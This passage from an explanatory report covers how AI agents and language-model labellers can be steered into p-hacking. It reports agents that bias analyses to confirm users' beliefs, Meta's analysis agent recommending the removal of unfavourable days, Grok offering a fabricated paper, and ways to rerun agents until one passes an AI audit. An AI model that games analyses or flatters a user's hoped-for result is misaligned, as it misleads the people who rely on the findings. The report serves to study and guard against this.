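The harshly critical instruction was more harmful. When the results contained a clear effect, 29 of 30 responses treated it as suspect, citing the sample size or the uniformity of the results. No response to the neutral instruction did this. A party that wants to cast doubt on a finding, such as a manufacturer facing a study of its product's harms, can therefore benefit from steering. The confounded result was the only one the model interpreted correctly whatever the instruction, in all 120 responses. That result was summarised as having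 failed its robustness check, which left the model little to decide.

These figures depend on the judge, whose labels were not always consistent. It marked at least 29 of the 30 critical responses to the clear effect as changed only in tone and 29 of the same 30 as changed in substance, even though Balani and Panda's definitions don't allow a response to have both labels.

Asher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Claude Code and Codex P-hack?*, tested agents on four political-science datasets whose published results were null or nearly null. They varied both the description of the research and the pressure to find a significant result. According to Balani and Panda, the agents refused direct requests for significant results, calling them scientific misconduct, and their estimates stayed stable. When the request was framed in certain other ways, the agents did search through specifications, and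 the estimates grew most in studies whose designs left the most choices open.

### Why the experiments disagree

| Experiment | Instruction | Specifications per run | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues | Opposing beliefs, with a reminder each round | 100, compulsory | Reported immigration estimates were 2.0 points apart |
| Bertran and colleagues | Opposing beliefs | Agent's choice | Support rates differed modestly |
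| Bertran and colleagues | Strong request for confirmation, compared with a sceptical belief | Agent's choice | Support rates differed by 34 to 66 points |
| Alizadeh and colleagues | One belief, compared with none | Agent's choice | No detectable change in estimates or verdicts |
| Alizadeh and colleagues | Request for confirmation, compared with none | Agent's choice | Claude Code's support rate rose from 10% to 90%, and Codex's from 15% to 25% |

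Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates from each run by an agent, while Miao and colleagues looked mainly at the one estimate the agent chose to report. If an agent runs 50 unbiased specifications and reports the most convenient one, the average of all 50 will not reveal the bias. Miao and colleagues also tested a larger contrast, comparing two opposing beliefs, whereas Alizadeh and colleagues compared one belief with a neutral prompt. Measurement cannot explain all of the disagreement, however, because in the experiment by Miao and colleagues the averages of all specifications under the two beliefs had also diverged by the tenth round.

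The difference between the studies may also come from the number of specifications the agents tried, or search budget. In the experiment by Miao and colleagues, agents with opposing beliefs began with nearly identical results, which agrees well with the other two studies. The gap appeared only after the agents had seen some results and tried again. Still, a large number of specifications is not enough to produce a gap. In the study by Alizadeh and colleagues, Claude Code averaged 53 models per run with the neutral prompt and Codex averaged 18, although both were free to stop much earlier. Those agents wrote a research plan before the analysis, while Miao and colleagues required theirs to revise their approach nine times in light of the results. The opportunity to react to results may matter more than the number of models.

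This explanation remains uncertain because Miao and colleagues changed several things at once. Their agents received a reminder of their perspective at the start of every round. The persona prompts also went somewhat beyond stating a belief, since they included instructions to approach the analysis from that perspective and to trust one's own judgement about which findings were credible. Measuring how much the number of rounds and the reminders each contributed would require an experiment that varies them separately.

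Freedom of choice has a less consistent effect than one might expect. Asher and colleagues found more inflation in flexible designs. In a small test whose result is consistent with this, Bertran and colleagues gave agents the written specification of one human team that had studied the football data, and let the agents depart from it where they thought this was justified. The agents' estimates clustered around the human team's.

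Removing some of the choices did not always help, though. Miao and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment with both the outcome and the measure of immigration fixed in advance, and still found a similar gap between personas. Bertran and colleagues found the largest shift in verdicts in the programming study, even though it was a randomised trial and so should have left analysts less room. They suggest that the size of the shift depended on the strength of the underlying effect. This is plausible, because when a result lies near the threshold for significance, even the small changes in the estimate that a less flexible design allows can reverse the verdict.

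The evidence is clearest for the effect of the instruction's strength, because two of the experiments varied it while keeping the agents and data the same. In Bertran and colleagues' experiment, the two beliefs produced similar results, but requests to confirm them produced very different ones. Claude Code followed the same pattern in Alizadeh and colleagues' experiment, at least in its verdicts. Codex did not, so the effect also depends on the agent, and a test of one agent may be a poor guide to another.

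The experiments suggest that when an honest user mentions a hunch to an AI analyst, the risk of biasing a single planned analysis is fairly small. The risk grows if the agent revises the analysis many times with the hunch in its context. Asking for confirmation of the hunch can bias some agents' results much more.

### What reviewers notice

A journal's reviewers normally see only the final analysis. Miao and colleagues imitated this by giving reviewers a summary of each reported specification, with about as much detail as a published paper contains, and asking whether the analysis had an error serious enough that readers should not trust the estimate. An AI reviewer, built on a different company's model from the one that did the analyses, passed 86% of the 160 reports. It passed reports from the two personas in each pair at similar rates, so the opposing conclusions did not arise because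 one side's analyses were worse.

Human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics then assessed a sample of 40 reports, three reviewers to each, without knowing that AI agents had written them. For 31 of the 40 reports (78%), at least two of the three reviewers gave a pass. Individual reviewers passed 69% on average. They often disagreed about which analyses were sound, with an agreement score of 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

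Two details weaken the comparison with ordinary peer review. Before the reviews, another agent had checked each script and repaired faulty statistical inference where necessary, so the pass rates describe corrected analyses. The AI reviewer's verdicts also matched the human majority on only 28 of the 40 reports, whereas a reviewer that passed everything would have matched on 31. The AI review is therefore weak evidence that any particular analysis was sound, although the human panel supports the broader claim that most were defensible.

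Bertran and colleagues gave their AI auditor much more information by showing it the full transcript of each run. It scored each transcript on 13 criteria, and 3,303 of the 4,946 runs passed. The table shows the share that failed.

| Model | Neutral | Asked for confirmation | Strongly asked for confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29% | 39% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5% | 41% | 48% |
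| Qwen3 235B | 19% | 33% | 57% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 29% | 82% | 84% |
| All models | 23% | 53% | 57% |

Agents given a belief but not asked to confirm it failed the audit about as often as neutral agents. The auditor found that agents asked to confirm the belief were far more likely to search through specifications and overstate their findings. Removing the failed runs narrowed the differences in support rates between personas but did not eliminate them.

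An auditor with the full transcript can therefore catch much of the deliberate steering that a reader of the final report would miss. But nearly half of the confirmation-seeking runs still passed, and an interested party can try again. If 57% of runs fail, there is an 81% chance that at least one of three independent runs passes. The party could also run the same kind of audit privately, discard the failures and submit a report that passed. The auditor in this experiment was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the models under test, and Bertran and colleagues regard the evaluation of such auditors as an unsolved problem.

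### Requests for significance at Meta

Experiments show what agents do when researchers deliberately steer them. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) instead describes what happened when employees of Meta, the owner of Facebook, used an agent in their ordinary work. The company runs A/B tests, randomised experiments that show different versions of a product to different users. The agent helps staff retrieve and check the results, and people then decide whether to launch the new version.

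Some staff wanted positive results and asked the agent to help find them. In a number of sessions it did, recommending techniques such as removing readings from unfavourable days. Other staff asked whether a treatment was significant during any seven-day period. A four-week test contains 22 overlapping periods of that length. Even if someone checked only the four separate weeks, a treatment with no effect would have about a 19% chance of reaching significance in at least one.

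Daley and colleagues designed the agent so that the language model chooses which procedures to run but conventional code calculates every number, so the model can't invent a result. This does not prevent p-hacking, because a correctly calculated result is still misleading if it comes from a week chosen because it looks favourable. Random assignment does not prevent it either, since staff can still choose among days, outcomes and subgroups.

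Meta now audits completed sessions for searches across outcomes or time periods, exclusions added after seeing the results, and tests extended after looking at the data. Staff may still look anywhere when diagnosing a fault, but decisions to launch a product should be based on the outcomes, success criteria and duration that the team set before the test began.

The paper shows that people with a stake in a result have asked a working AI analyst to p-hack, and that it sometimes complied. It doesn't report how many sessions were involved, or whether any product reached the public because of a manipulated test. It also doesn't compare the agent with the human analysts staff would otherwise have consulted, some of whom might also have complied.

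### Refusals as a safeguard

The simplest safeguard would be for an AI analyst to refuse when a company or litigant asks it to manufacture a finding. Asher and colleagues found that coding agents do refuse blunt requests. These refusals have some value because they stop careless users, who also learn that what they want is misconduct.

Language models vary in how readily they refuse to help with questionable scientific papers. In March 2026, *Nature* reported a test of this initiated by Paul Ginsparg, the founder of the preprint repository arXiv, and the researcher Alexander Alemi. Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper* describes the test's five classes of request, which ranged from naive curiosity about where amateurs can post their theories to deliberate fraud, such as submitting bad papers in a competitor's name. Semafor's *AI is prepared to commit science fraud,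 research finds* summarises the results for 13 models. xAI's Grok offered a "completely fictional" paper, while Anthropic's Claude usually resisted.

Claude Code designed and ran most of this test, so a product of the company whose models did well shaped the questions. The results are also only indirectly relevant to p-hacking, because a request to invent a paper is recognisable as fraud from its wording, while a request to p-hack can look like good practice. Careful researchers routinely ask for alternative control variables, samples and statistical models to check whether a finding is robust. An interested party may ask for the same analyses and then publish only the most favourable one. That misconduct happens after the session has ended, so the model cannot observe it.

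Refusals also don't prevent steering that contains no improper request. Miao and colleagues used personas that included a request for rigorous analysis, and the agents produced biased sets of results without any instruction to p-hack. In the experiment by Bertran and colleagues, agents often complied with an open request to p-hack, which suggests that a user who meets a refusal can try another model. Two of the four models in that experiment have openly available weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them without a company monitoring the requests.

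More capable models should make fewer mistakes, but they may still let a user's wishes shape their conclusions. *Intelligence Without Integrity (2026)* distinguishes an analyst's ability to find the truth from its resistance to influences other than evidence. When the user asked for confirmation, the verdicts of Claude Opus 4.7, the newest Claude model in these experiments, reversed almost completely. GPT-5.5's verdicts changed much less under the same prompt. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, but no comparable results are available for them, and the difference between these two models gives little basis for predicting how the newer ones would behave.

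The most basic limit on refusals is that an interested party does not need to steer the agent to get a favourable result. AI analysts often reach different verdicts from the same data and the same neutral prompt. In the experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues, Claude Code reported that the immigration hypothesis was supported in two of its 20 neutral runs, and Codex did so in three. If those rates are accurate, seven neutral runs of Claude Code or five of Codex would have a better than even chance of producing at least one supportive report. Unlike alternative specifications, whose results are usually correlated, these runs are independent because each starts with no memory of the others. The party could then publish the supportive report together with its neutral prompt, and no model would have received a request that it ought to refuse.

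## Choosing the AI that labels the data

If a language model labels the data, an interested party can influence a result before anyone runs a statistical test. Many studies start from texts, images or records that someone must turn into a variable. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) describes how researchers who once trained teams of human coders can now have a model classify thousands of posts, survey answers or speeches in minutes.

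Suppose the pizza chain wants to know whether guests who pay $8 complain more than guests who pay $4, and has 1,000 written comments from each group. A researcher first writes a codebook, which defines the categories. Here, a complaint is any expression of dissatisfaction. The researcher then turns the codebook into a prompt, picks a model and fixes its settings, such as how random its answers are. The model labels each comment 1 (complaint) or 0 (no complaint), and a regression compares the two groups, usually treating the labels as error-free.

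Different prompts, models and settings give different labels, which can lead to different conclusions. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) uses the term LLM hacking for wrong statistical conclusions that result from these choices, by accident or design. LLM hacking adds to ordinary p-hacking, since a researcher can produce several sets of labels and then try several specifications on each.

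### How labelling errors bias a result

Suppose 200 guests in each group really complain, so price makes no difference to the number of complaints. The $8 guests often complain about the price, and the $4 guests about the queue. Prompt A covers complaints about the food, the service or the queue, so the model misses 60 price complaints from the $8 group. Prompt B covers the food, the service or the price, so the model misses 60 queue complaints from the $4 group.

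| Labels | Complaints, $8 guests | Complaints, $4 guests | Accuracy | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 200 (20%) | 200 (20%) | 100% | 0 |
| Prompt A | 140 (14%) | 200 (20%) | 97% | −6 points |
| Prompt B | 200 (20%) | 140 (14%) | 97% | +6 points |

Both false gaps are highly significant (p < 0.001). A chain defending a price rise could publish the first, and a consumer group opposing it could publish the second. If *Y* is the correct label, *Ŷ* the model's label and *e* = *Ŷ* − *Y* the error, then

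measured gap = true gap + (average *e* for $8 guests − average *e* for $4 guests)

The bias depends on how the errors are split between the groups, which can vary even when the total number of errors, and therefore the accuracy, stays the same. As in the coffee example, more data would not remove the bias.

Purely random errors are less dangerous than systematic ones. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that random errors weaken associations, whereas systematic errors push results in one direction. If a model flipped 15% of the labels at random, a real gap would shrink to 70% of its size but keep its sign. Language models also make systematic errors. For example, *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) notes that they tend to prefer longer, more detailed options, which would favour any group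 that writes longer texts.

*Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) compared the two kinds of error in a simulated drug-safety study with 10,000 patient records and a true effect of 1.0. The least accurate labeller, with random errors and 85% accuracy, came closest to the true effect with an estimate of 0.62. The other two labellers were 94% accurate. One missed more side effects among patients on the new drug and gave an estimate of 0.37, while the other missed more in the comparison group and gave 1.43.

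They then relabelled the texts from two published studies with eight models. The first was a randomised trial of a literacy programme, in which human graders' scores had given an effect of 0.44. All eight models found a significant benefit, but their estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. The model whose scores agreed best with the human graders' did not give the estimate closest to 0.44. Random assignment doesn't remove this problem, because a programme that changes how pupils write can also change the mistakes a model makes in grading their writing.

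The second study found that Russian state television was more likely to mention the country's officials in good economic news than in bad. Some models reproduced this result, but two of the eight reversed it. The labellers, including the original crowdworkers, disagreed with each other on 29% to 66% of the news items. With this much disagreement, the crowdworkers' labels can't be assumed to be correct either.

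### Searching for a favourable labeller

Baumann and colleagues measured how often someone could find a labeller whose labels lead to a wrong conclusion. They collected 37 labelling tasks, such as detecting hate speech or classifying sentences in party manifestos, from 21 social-science datasets that already had human labels. Eighteen models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and GPT-4o families labelled the texts with five to seven plausible prompts per task, some of which were only paraphrases of others. This produced 13 million labels.

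The team then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing how often a label occurred in two groups of texts. Some hypotheses used groups from the original data, such as male and female authors, and others grouped texts by features such as whether they contained a certain keyword. For each hypothesis, the team ran the same regression on the human labels and on each set of model labels, and treated the human result as correct.

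| Wrong conclusion | Attainable with any of the 18 models | Attainable with the seven best models |
|---|---|---|
| A significant effect where the human labels show none | 94.4% | 69.7% |
| No significant effect where the human labels show one | 98.1% | 68.1% |
| A significant effect in the opposite direction | 68.3% | 19.9% |

These figures are the shares of hypotheses for which at least one combination of model and prompt gave the wrong conclusion. A false effect in a particular direction was harder to get. With all 18 models, some combination gave a false effect with a positive coefficient for 71% of the null hypotheses, and one with a negative coefficient for 83%. With the seven best models, the figures were 38% and 43%.

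Searching for a model and prompt that give a favourable result is cheap. Baumann and colleagues paid about $520 for all the work by their two OpenAI models, or around $1.30 for each combination of task, model and prompt. The search is also hard for a reader to detect. Thomas and colleagues point out that someone who reruns the reported prompt on the reported model may well get similar labels, so the result looks reproducible even though the researcher chose the prompt because it produced that result.

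### The risk to honest researchers

An honest researcher who picks one reasonable model and prompt can also reach a wrong conclusion by accident. To measure this risk, Baumann and colleagues averaged over all the combinations instead of looking for the worst one. They averaged the rate of false positives among null hypotheses with the rate of missed or reversed effects among the others. The result was 31% for GPT-4o, the best model, and 50% for the smallest Llama model. Labels assigned at random would give 53%.

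The risk varied widely between tasks:

| Task | Smallest Llama model | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting humour | 37% | 2% |
| Classifying survey answers by political issue | 50% | 21% |
| Identifying stance on climate change | 58% | 23% |
| Detecting explicit hate speech | 46% | 26% |
| Detecting COVID-19 misinformation | 35% | 39% |
| Classifying the ideology of news articles | 58% | 49% |

More accurate labels usually lowered the risk of wrong conclusions, but in one task on children's essays, some labels with an F1 score of 93% still led to wrong conclusions half the time. (F1 combines the share of a model's positive labels that are correct with the share of true cases it finds.) High agreement between human coders did not predict a low risk.

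Adding examples to the prompt or giving more detailed instructions accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in a statistical model of what predicts a wrong conclusion. The analysis held accuracy constant, so this figure excludes any benefit from prompts that made the labels more accurate. A typical language model's best and worst prompts differed by more than ten points in F1. A good prompt is therefore worth having, but it can't guarantee that the remaining errors fall equally on both groups.

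The risk figures partly reflect the sharp significance threshold, because a tiny difference between the human and model estimates counts as a false positive if it moves p from 0.06 to 0.04. The false-positive rate approached 70% near the threshold, but substantial risk remained far from it. The human and model estimates differed significantly in about 58% to 66% of the wrong conclusions, depending on the model, and the rest may include many borderline results.

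Many researchers do not check for these errors. Baumann and colleagues reviewed 93 papers on labelling with language models and found that 85 recommended the practice, at least under some conditions. Forty-eight of those 85 ignored the need to validate the model.

### Newer models

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and far more capable models now exist. In the study, larger models did better, but with diminishing returns. The Llama models' risk fell by 14 percentage points between 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, but by only five between 8 billion and 70 billion.

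More capable models do not always label data much better. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) compared models' labels with experts' labels for features such as emotional appeals in online posts. GPT-5-chat had an F1 score of 0.80, against 0.79 for GPT-4o. Letting models reason at length before answering lowered scores by two to four points. *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments* (2026) found that models matched human coders on only some categories. Neither result shows how often newer models lead to wrong statistical conclusions.

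Thomas and colleagues tested this more directly with 20 models, including several released in 2026. They used two tasks in which the wanted effect did not exist: finding AI-written peer reviews among reviews from 2020, and judging whether people ate fewer calories on the second of two ordinary days. Some prompts and settings still produced false effects. Seven of them did so on the last model before the team registered its plan, but only one of the seven did so on the next eligible model, Grok 4.20. The team therefore proposes that researchers commit in advance to using a model that has not yet been released.

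The experiment used a lenient definition of a false effect. In the calorie task, a model only had to choose the second day in at least 53 of 100 cases, which would happen about 31% of the time by random guessing. Statistical significance would have required 59. The experiment therefore supports the claim that errors differ between models better than the claim that newer models make it easy to obtain a significant false finding.

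### Correcting the labels with a human sample

The main remedy Baumann and colleagues tested was to have people label a small random sample of the texts. A researcher can analyse that sample alone, combine it with the model's labels, or use it to estimate and remove the model's errors.

Simply mixing human and AI labels still gave false positives for 30% to 38% of null hypotheses, compared with about 10% for 100 human labels alone. Statistical corrections also reduced false positives. One of them, confidence-driven inference, reached the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels.

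Another correction is design-based supervised learning, which Egami and Shin (2026) set out in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*. When the label is the outcome of a regression, its simplest form replaces each model label *Ŷ* with

*Ŷ* + (*R*/*ρ*)(*Y* − *Ŷ*)

Here *ρ* is the probability that a person checks the text, and *R* is 1 if someone checks it and 0 otherwise. If people check a random tenth of the comments, each error they find counts ten times, to account for errors in the comments they didn't check. With Prompt A, they would find about six missed complaints among 100 checked comments from $8 guests. The correction would add about 60 complaints, bringing the total from 140 back to 200. The corrected total is right on average whatever mistakes the model makes, provided the human labels are correct and the researcher knows *ρ*.

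The correction adds random variation, because the checkers might happen to find three missed complaints, or nine. In this example, the standard error of the gap would be about 2.9 percentage points after the correction, compared with 5.7 for the 200 human labels alone and 1.8 if people labelled all 2,000 comments. If the real gap were six points, a test would detect it roughly half the time with the correction, less than a fifth of the time with the 200 human labels alone, and about 90% of the time if people labelled every comment.

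Baumann and colleagues found the same trade-off between false positives and missed effects. Corrections raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points compared with mixing human and model labels without correction. On average, 1,000 human labels alone did better than any method that included model labels, with an overall risk of about 20%.

That seems to conflict with the pizza example, and with Egami and Shin's view that using only human labels wastes information. The model's accuracy may explain the difference. If a share *p* of texts belongs to a category, the simple correction beats human labels alone roughly when the model's error rate is below *p*(1 − *p*). For complaints, where *p* is 20%, the limit is 16%. For a category that covers 2% of texts, the limit is about 2%, which few models would meet on a difficult task. Baumann and colleagues split tasks with many categories,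 48 in one case, into separate yes-or-no labels, so many of their categories were probably rare.

Researchers have since looked for ways to use fewer human labels. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends combining labels from several models and prompts, and suggests that experts typically need to label only 5% to 10% of the texts. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that keeping a model's probability for each label, instead of only the most likely label, can make the corrected estimates more efficient.

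Egami and Shin's new method needs no human labels. It uses at least three imperfect labellers and estimates each one's error rates from their patterns of agreement. If a labeller finds 70% of the complaints in a group and never mislabels other texts as complaints, dividing its count by 0.7 gives the true number. The method assumes that the labellers' errors are independent once the analysis accounts for the correct label and the recorded features of the text and the study. Models that share training data may well make the same mistakes for reasons that no recorded feature captures, which can bias the estimates.

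None of these corrections stops a determined party from searching for a favourable result. A valid correction gives each test a 5% false-positive rate, but the party can repeat the test with another model or a new human sample and report the best result. It can also write the codebook. If the pizza chain defines a complaint as dissatisfaction with the food, the service or the queue, human coders will leave out remarks about the price too. Prompt A's labels will then be 100% accurate, leaving no errors to correct.

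## Mass-produced papers in academic journals

Authors who need publications can use almost any significant result, as can paper mills, businesses that produce low-quality or fabricated manuscripts for paying clients. Both benefit most from a large public dataset that contains many possible results. Since 2022, health journals have published hundreds of formulaic papers based on one such dataset, although AI's contribution is harder to establish.

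### The template

The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) is a US government survey that recruits about 10,000 people in each two-year cycle, interviews and examines them, and runs laboratory tests. The 2021–2023 data include more than 700 variables. Anyone can download the data, and free packages for the programming languages R and Python automate much of the extraction and analysis.

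An author picks one predictor, such as vitamin D in the blood, one disease, such as depression, and a range of survey years. A logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of having the disease change with the predictor, then gives a p-value. The author usually repeats the regression with more control variables, such as age, sex and smoking, and writes up the result in a standard form. Changing the predictor or the disease is enough to produce another paper.

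*Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) reports published papers of this kind covering 169 predictors and 138 health conditions. Pairing every predictor with every condition gives 23,322 possible analyses. If none of the pairs were related, about 1,170 would still be significant at the 0.05 level. Authors can also choose which years to analyse, and the ten survey cycles from 1999 to 2018 give 55 unbroken ranges. They can also swap the predictor and the outcome. One paper linked C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, to gum disease, while another used health behaviour to predict high levels of the same protein.

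*Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science* describes how a group could correlate a matrix of such variables and look for significant relationships without a hypothesis. A paper mill that does this doesn't need to fake data or images, and its papers gain instant credibility from the survey's reputation.

### What the NHANES papers reveal

Suchak and colleagues searched for papers whose titles mentioned NHANES, an association or correlation, and a population or cross-sectional study. They kept those that linked a single predictor to a health condition, which left 341 papers in 147 journals. Journals published about four of these papers a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October.

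Depression was the most popular condition, with 28 papers, each reporting a significant association. None corrected for the other 27 tests. Suchak and colleagues therefore treated all 28 as one set and applied the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the results that remain significant. With *m* tests, the correction changes the *i*-th smallest p-value to roughly

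*p* × (*m*/*i*) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m*)

For 28 tests, the last factor is about 3.93. Inflammatory bowel disease had the 13th smallest p-value, 0.002, so its corrected value is 0.002 × 28/13 × 3.93, or 0.017.

| Predictor of depression | Original p-value | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Vitamin C in the diet | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| Inflammatory bowel disease | 0.002 | 0.017 |
| Muscle mass | 0.008 | 0.059 |
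| Vitamin D in the blood | 0.032 | 0.153 |
| Blood pressure | 0.044 | 0.173 |

Only 13 of the 28 associations remained significant, but that number depends heavily on the method. The factor of 3.93 allows for correlated tests, and the more common Benjamini–Hochberg correction omits it. Under that milder correction, all 28 would have remained significant, because every p-value was already below 0.05. But setting *m* to 28 counts only the analyses that found an association and were published. If researchers had tested 280 predictors of depression and published the 28 significant ones, the milder correction would leave the same 13. Suchak and colleagues did not think it possible to identify the true number of hypotheses.

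Even without the correction, the 28 papers look like a mixture of real associations and false positives. Thirteen of the 28 p-values, or 46%, lie between 0.02 and 0.05. About 15% of significant results would fall in that range if every study had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, compared with 60% if no effects existed.

Evidence of selective analysis comes from 14 papers on the systemic immune-inflammation index, a measure calculated from blood-cell counts. Four used all the survey years available when they appeared, and ten used only some without explaining why. Two papers linked the index to diabetes, one with data from 2003 to 2018 and the other from 2017 to 2020, although the data ran from 1999 to 2020. Some gaps were smaller, such as in a paper on kidney stones that left out only the last two years. An unexplained range of years is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that the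 authors tried other ranges and disliked the results.

Suchak and colleagues did not measure AI use or attribute any paper to a mill. The timing only partly supports the idea that language models caused the surge. The first jump, to 33 papers in 2022, came almost entirely before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that November. The share of papers with a primary affiliation in China also rose, from two of 25 between 2014 and 2020 to 292 of 316 between 2021 and 2024. Suchak and colleagues suggest that career incentives there may have played a part, or that small groups may have learned to produce manuscripts in bulk. Faster writing with language models could explain the steeper rise in 2023 and 2024, but so could a successful template spreading among authors under pressure to publish.

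### Duplicate papers and other datasets

Some papers used the same predictor and disease as an earlier paper. *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* (Maupin, Suchak and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,465 NHANES papers on common predictors and outcomes, published between January 2021 and July 2025. It found that 411 of them, or 12%, analysed the same predictor and outcome as at least one other paper, with at most minor differences in age range, sex or survey years. There were 12 such papers in 2022 and 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled. Six papers in a single year linked chronic kidney disease to the oxidative balance score. Journals sometimes published a pair they had already covered, and *Frontiers in Nutrition* did so 29 times.

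A reader could mistake six such papers for six confirmations, but they analyse overlapping samples of the same survey participants.

To test whether language models could produce duplicates that escape detection, three members of the team each had a model reword published papers. They also altered the numbers to imitate a slightly different sample. Each manuscript took about two hours. The team then ran all three through iThenticate, a plagiarism checker that major publishers use. No single source accounted for more than 5% of any text, which was the team's threshold for concern. The test covered only three manuscripts, and although it shows that this method works, it does not show that the 411 papers were produced this way. Because the numbers were invented, submitting such a manuscript would be fabrication, whereas many of the real duplicates may contain correct calculations from real data.

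Editors have noticed similar papers from other datasets. *Journal of Global Health's Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories* raises concerns about the UK Biobank, a health database open to approved researchers, and the Global Burden of Disease studies, whose published tables authors can extract and republish. Many of the UK Biobank papers use Mendelian randomisation, which treats genetic variants linked to an exposure as stand-ins for the exposure. The method can help separate cause from correlation, but these papers often don't explain why the exposure should affect the disease. AI Directory's *Scientists say AI-made papers are flooding peer review* describes how the researcher Peter Degen noticed a burst of citations to a 2017 paper and traced it to many similar "prediction" studies of one public health dataset. These accounts are much less detailed than the NHANES counts.

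### Restrictions on public-data papers

Frontiers, which published 29% of the duplicates that Maupin and colleagues found, has since tightened its rules. 康 (2026) gives the details in *AI生成「無意義研究」湧入醫學期刊 審稿挑戰嚴峻*, a Chinese-language summary of a MedPage Today article. Elena Vicario, Frontiers' head of research integrity, said that authors who rely only on public data, bioinformatics or Mendelian randomisation must now add new experimental validation or further data from their own institution. In the previous year, Frontiers had rejected more than 12,000 manuscripts as simple queries of public data. Over 3,000 of them used NHANES, nearly nine times the total number of published papers in the 2025 count.

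However, researchers can submit a rejected manuscript to another journal. If each journal has a 10% chance of accepting it, and their decisions are independent, an author who tries ten journals has a 65% chance of publication. Maupin and colleagues warn that publishers' restrictions may have diverted low-quality submissions instead of reducing them. The Frontiers rule also hinders honest researchers who have a good question but only public data to answer it, and a paper mill could satisfy the rule by inventing the additional data.

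The *Journal of Global Health* wrote reporting guidelines for papers on open datasets to prevent duplicate publication and the misuse of statistical inference. Suchak and colleagues want editors to reject formulaic papers before review and offer a template rejection letter, adapted from one for Mendelian randomisation papers. They also recommend specialist statistical reviewers, and analysis of the full dataset unless authors can justify using a subset. They propose that data providers require an application and issue an account number that any resulting paper must quote. The UK Biobank already controls access in a similar way. Its experience suggests that an application process is not enough to prevent formulaic papers, although an auditable record would make it easier to notice when a team had changed its question.

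### Fully automated papers in economics

NHANES papers follow a fixed recipe, but AI agents can also produce papers in fields where the analysis requires more judgement. In *Agentic AI and Social Science Research Practice*, Pepinsky (2026) estimates that he could have a draft article in ten minutes with only a dataset and its codebook. He thinks the statistics would probably be correct and the interpretation probably wrong. The economist Scott Cunningham had an agent write a paper on marijuana legalisation and the labour market in about three and a half hours. *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship*, by Robert Novy-Marx and Mihail Velikov, discusses AI-produced papers in finance.

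The University of Zurich's Autonomous Policy Evaluation project (APE) has generated about a thousand economics papers. *An end-to-end AI pipeline for policy evaluation papers* (2026) justifies the project on the grounds that most policies around the world never receive a rigorous evaluation. According to a summary of *Project APE*, a description of the method by Social Catalyst Lab, which runs the project, Claude Code proposes the idea, fetches real public data, writes and runs the analysis, drafts the paper and revises it in response to reviews by other models. The lab publishes the papers along with their code, earlier versions and failures.

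The lab also enters its papers in a tournament against published economics research. A language model compares two papers at a time, and the results determine each paper's Elo rating, as in chess. Zampa (2026), in *Following the Crowd*, collected the ratings of 981 AI papers and 41 human ones in April 2026. The AI papers averaged 1263 and the human papers 1743, so a typical human paper would win about 94% of its matches against a typical AI paper. The AI papers did better on topics economists had already studied heavily.

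These ratings reflect a language model's preferences, and the comparison is demanding because the human papers came from leading journals. Cunningham argues in *Claude Code 29* that it matters more whether AI papers can get past the editors of the specialist journals where most economists publish.

In March 2026, Cunningham examined whether the project's agents p-hack. He used Claude Code to extract 651 APE papers and sent them to OpenAI for analysis, according to Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35* (2026). *Scott's Mixtape*, Personal Learnings' digest of his newsletter, reports that he found a spike in *t*-statistics at 2, just above the usual significance threshold of 1.96, and concluded that the agents had p-hacked. He withdrew the claim three days later, after a reader's question.

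The spike came from rounding. A *t*-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and Cunningham had calculated it from the rounded numbers printed in the papers. If a paper prints an estimate of 0.02 and a standard error of 0.01, the result is exactly 2, but the unrounded *t*-statistic could be anywhere between 1 and 5. When he dropped the values of exactly 2, his measure of bunching fell from 1.52 to 1.02, where 1 means no bunching. The same problem had already affected research on papers by human economists. *Methods Matter*, a comment in the *American Economic Review*, found that the evidence of p-hacking in one common type of study disappeared after an adjustment for rounding errors.

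Cunningham's corrected result gives no sign that the APE agents searched for significance, but the test would miss some kinds of search, such as one that continues well past the threshold or looks for an estimate with a particular sign. The agents also had little reason to p-hack, since the tournament judge's instructions reward credible research designs even when the result is null. In another experiment, he had 300 Claude agents estimate how minimum wages affect employment, and gave some of them a reason to p-hack by priming them to expect job losses. According to Personal Learnings, the primed agents changed the statistical model, the years covered and how they measured the policy, and their estimates became more negative. Automation alone may therefore matter less than what the person running the agents wants to find.

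### How many researchers use coding agents

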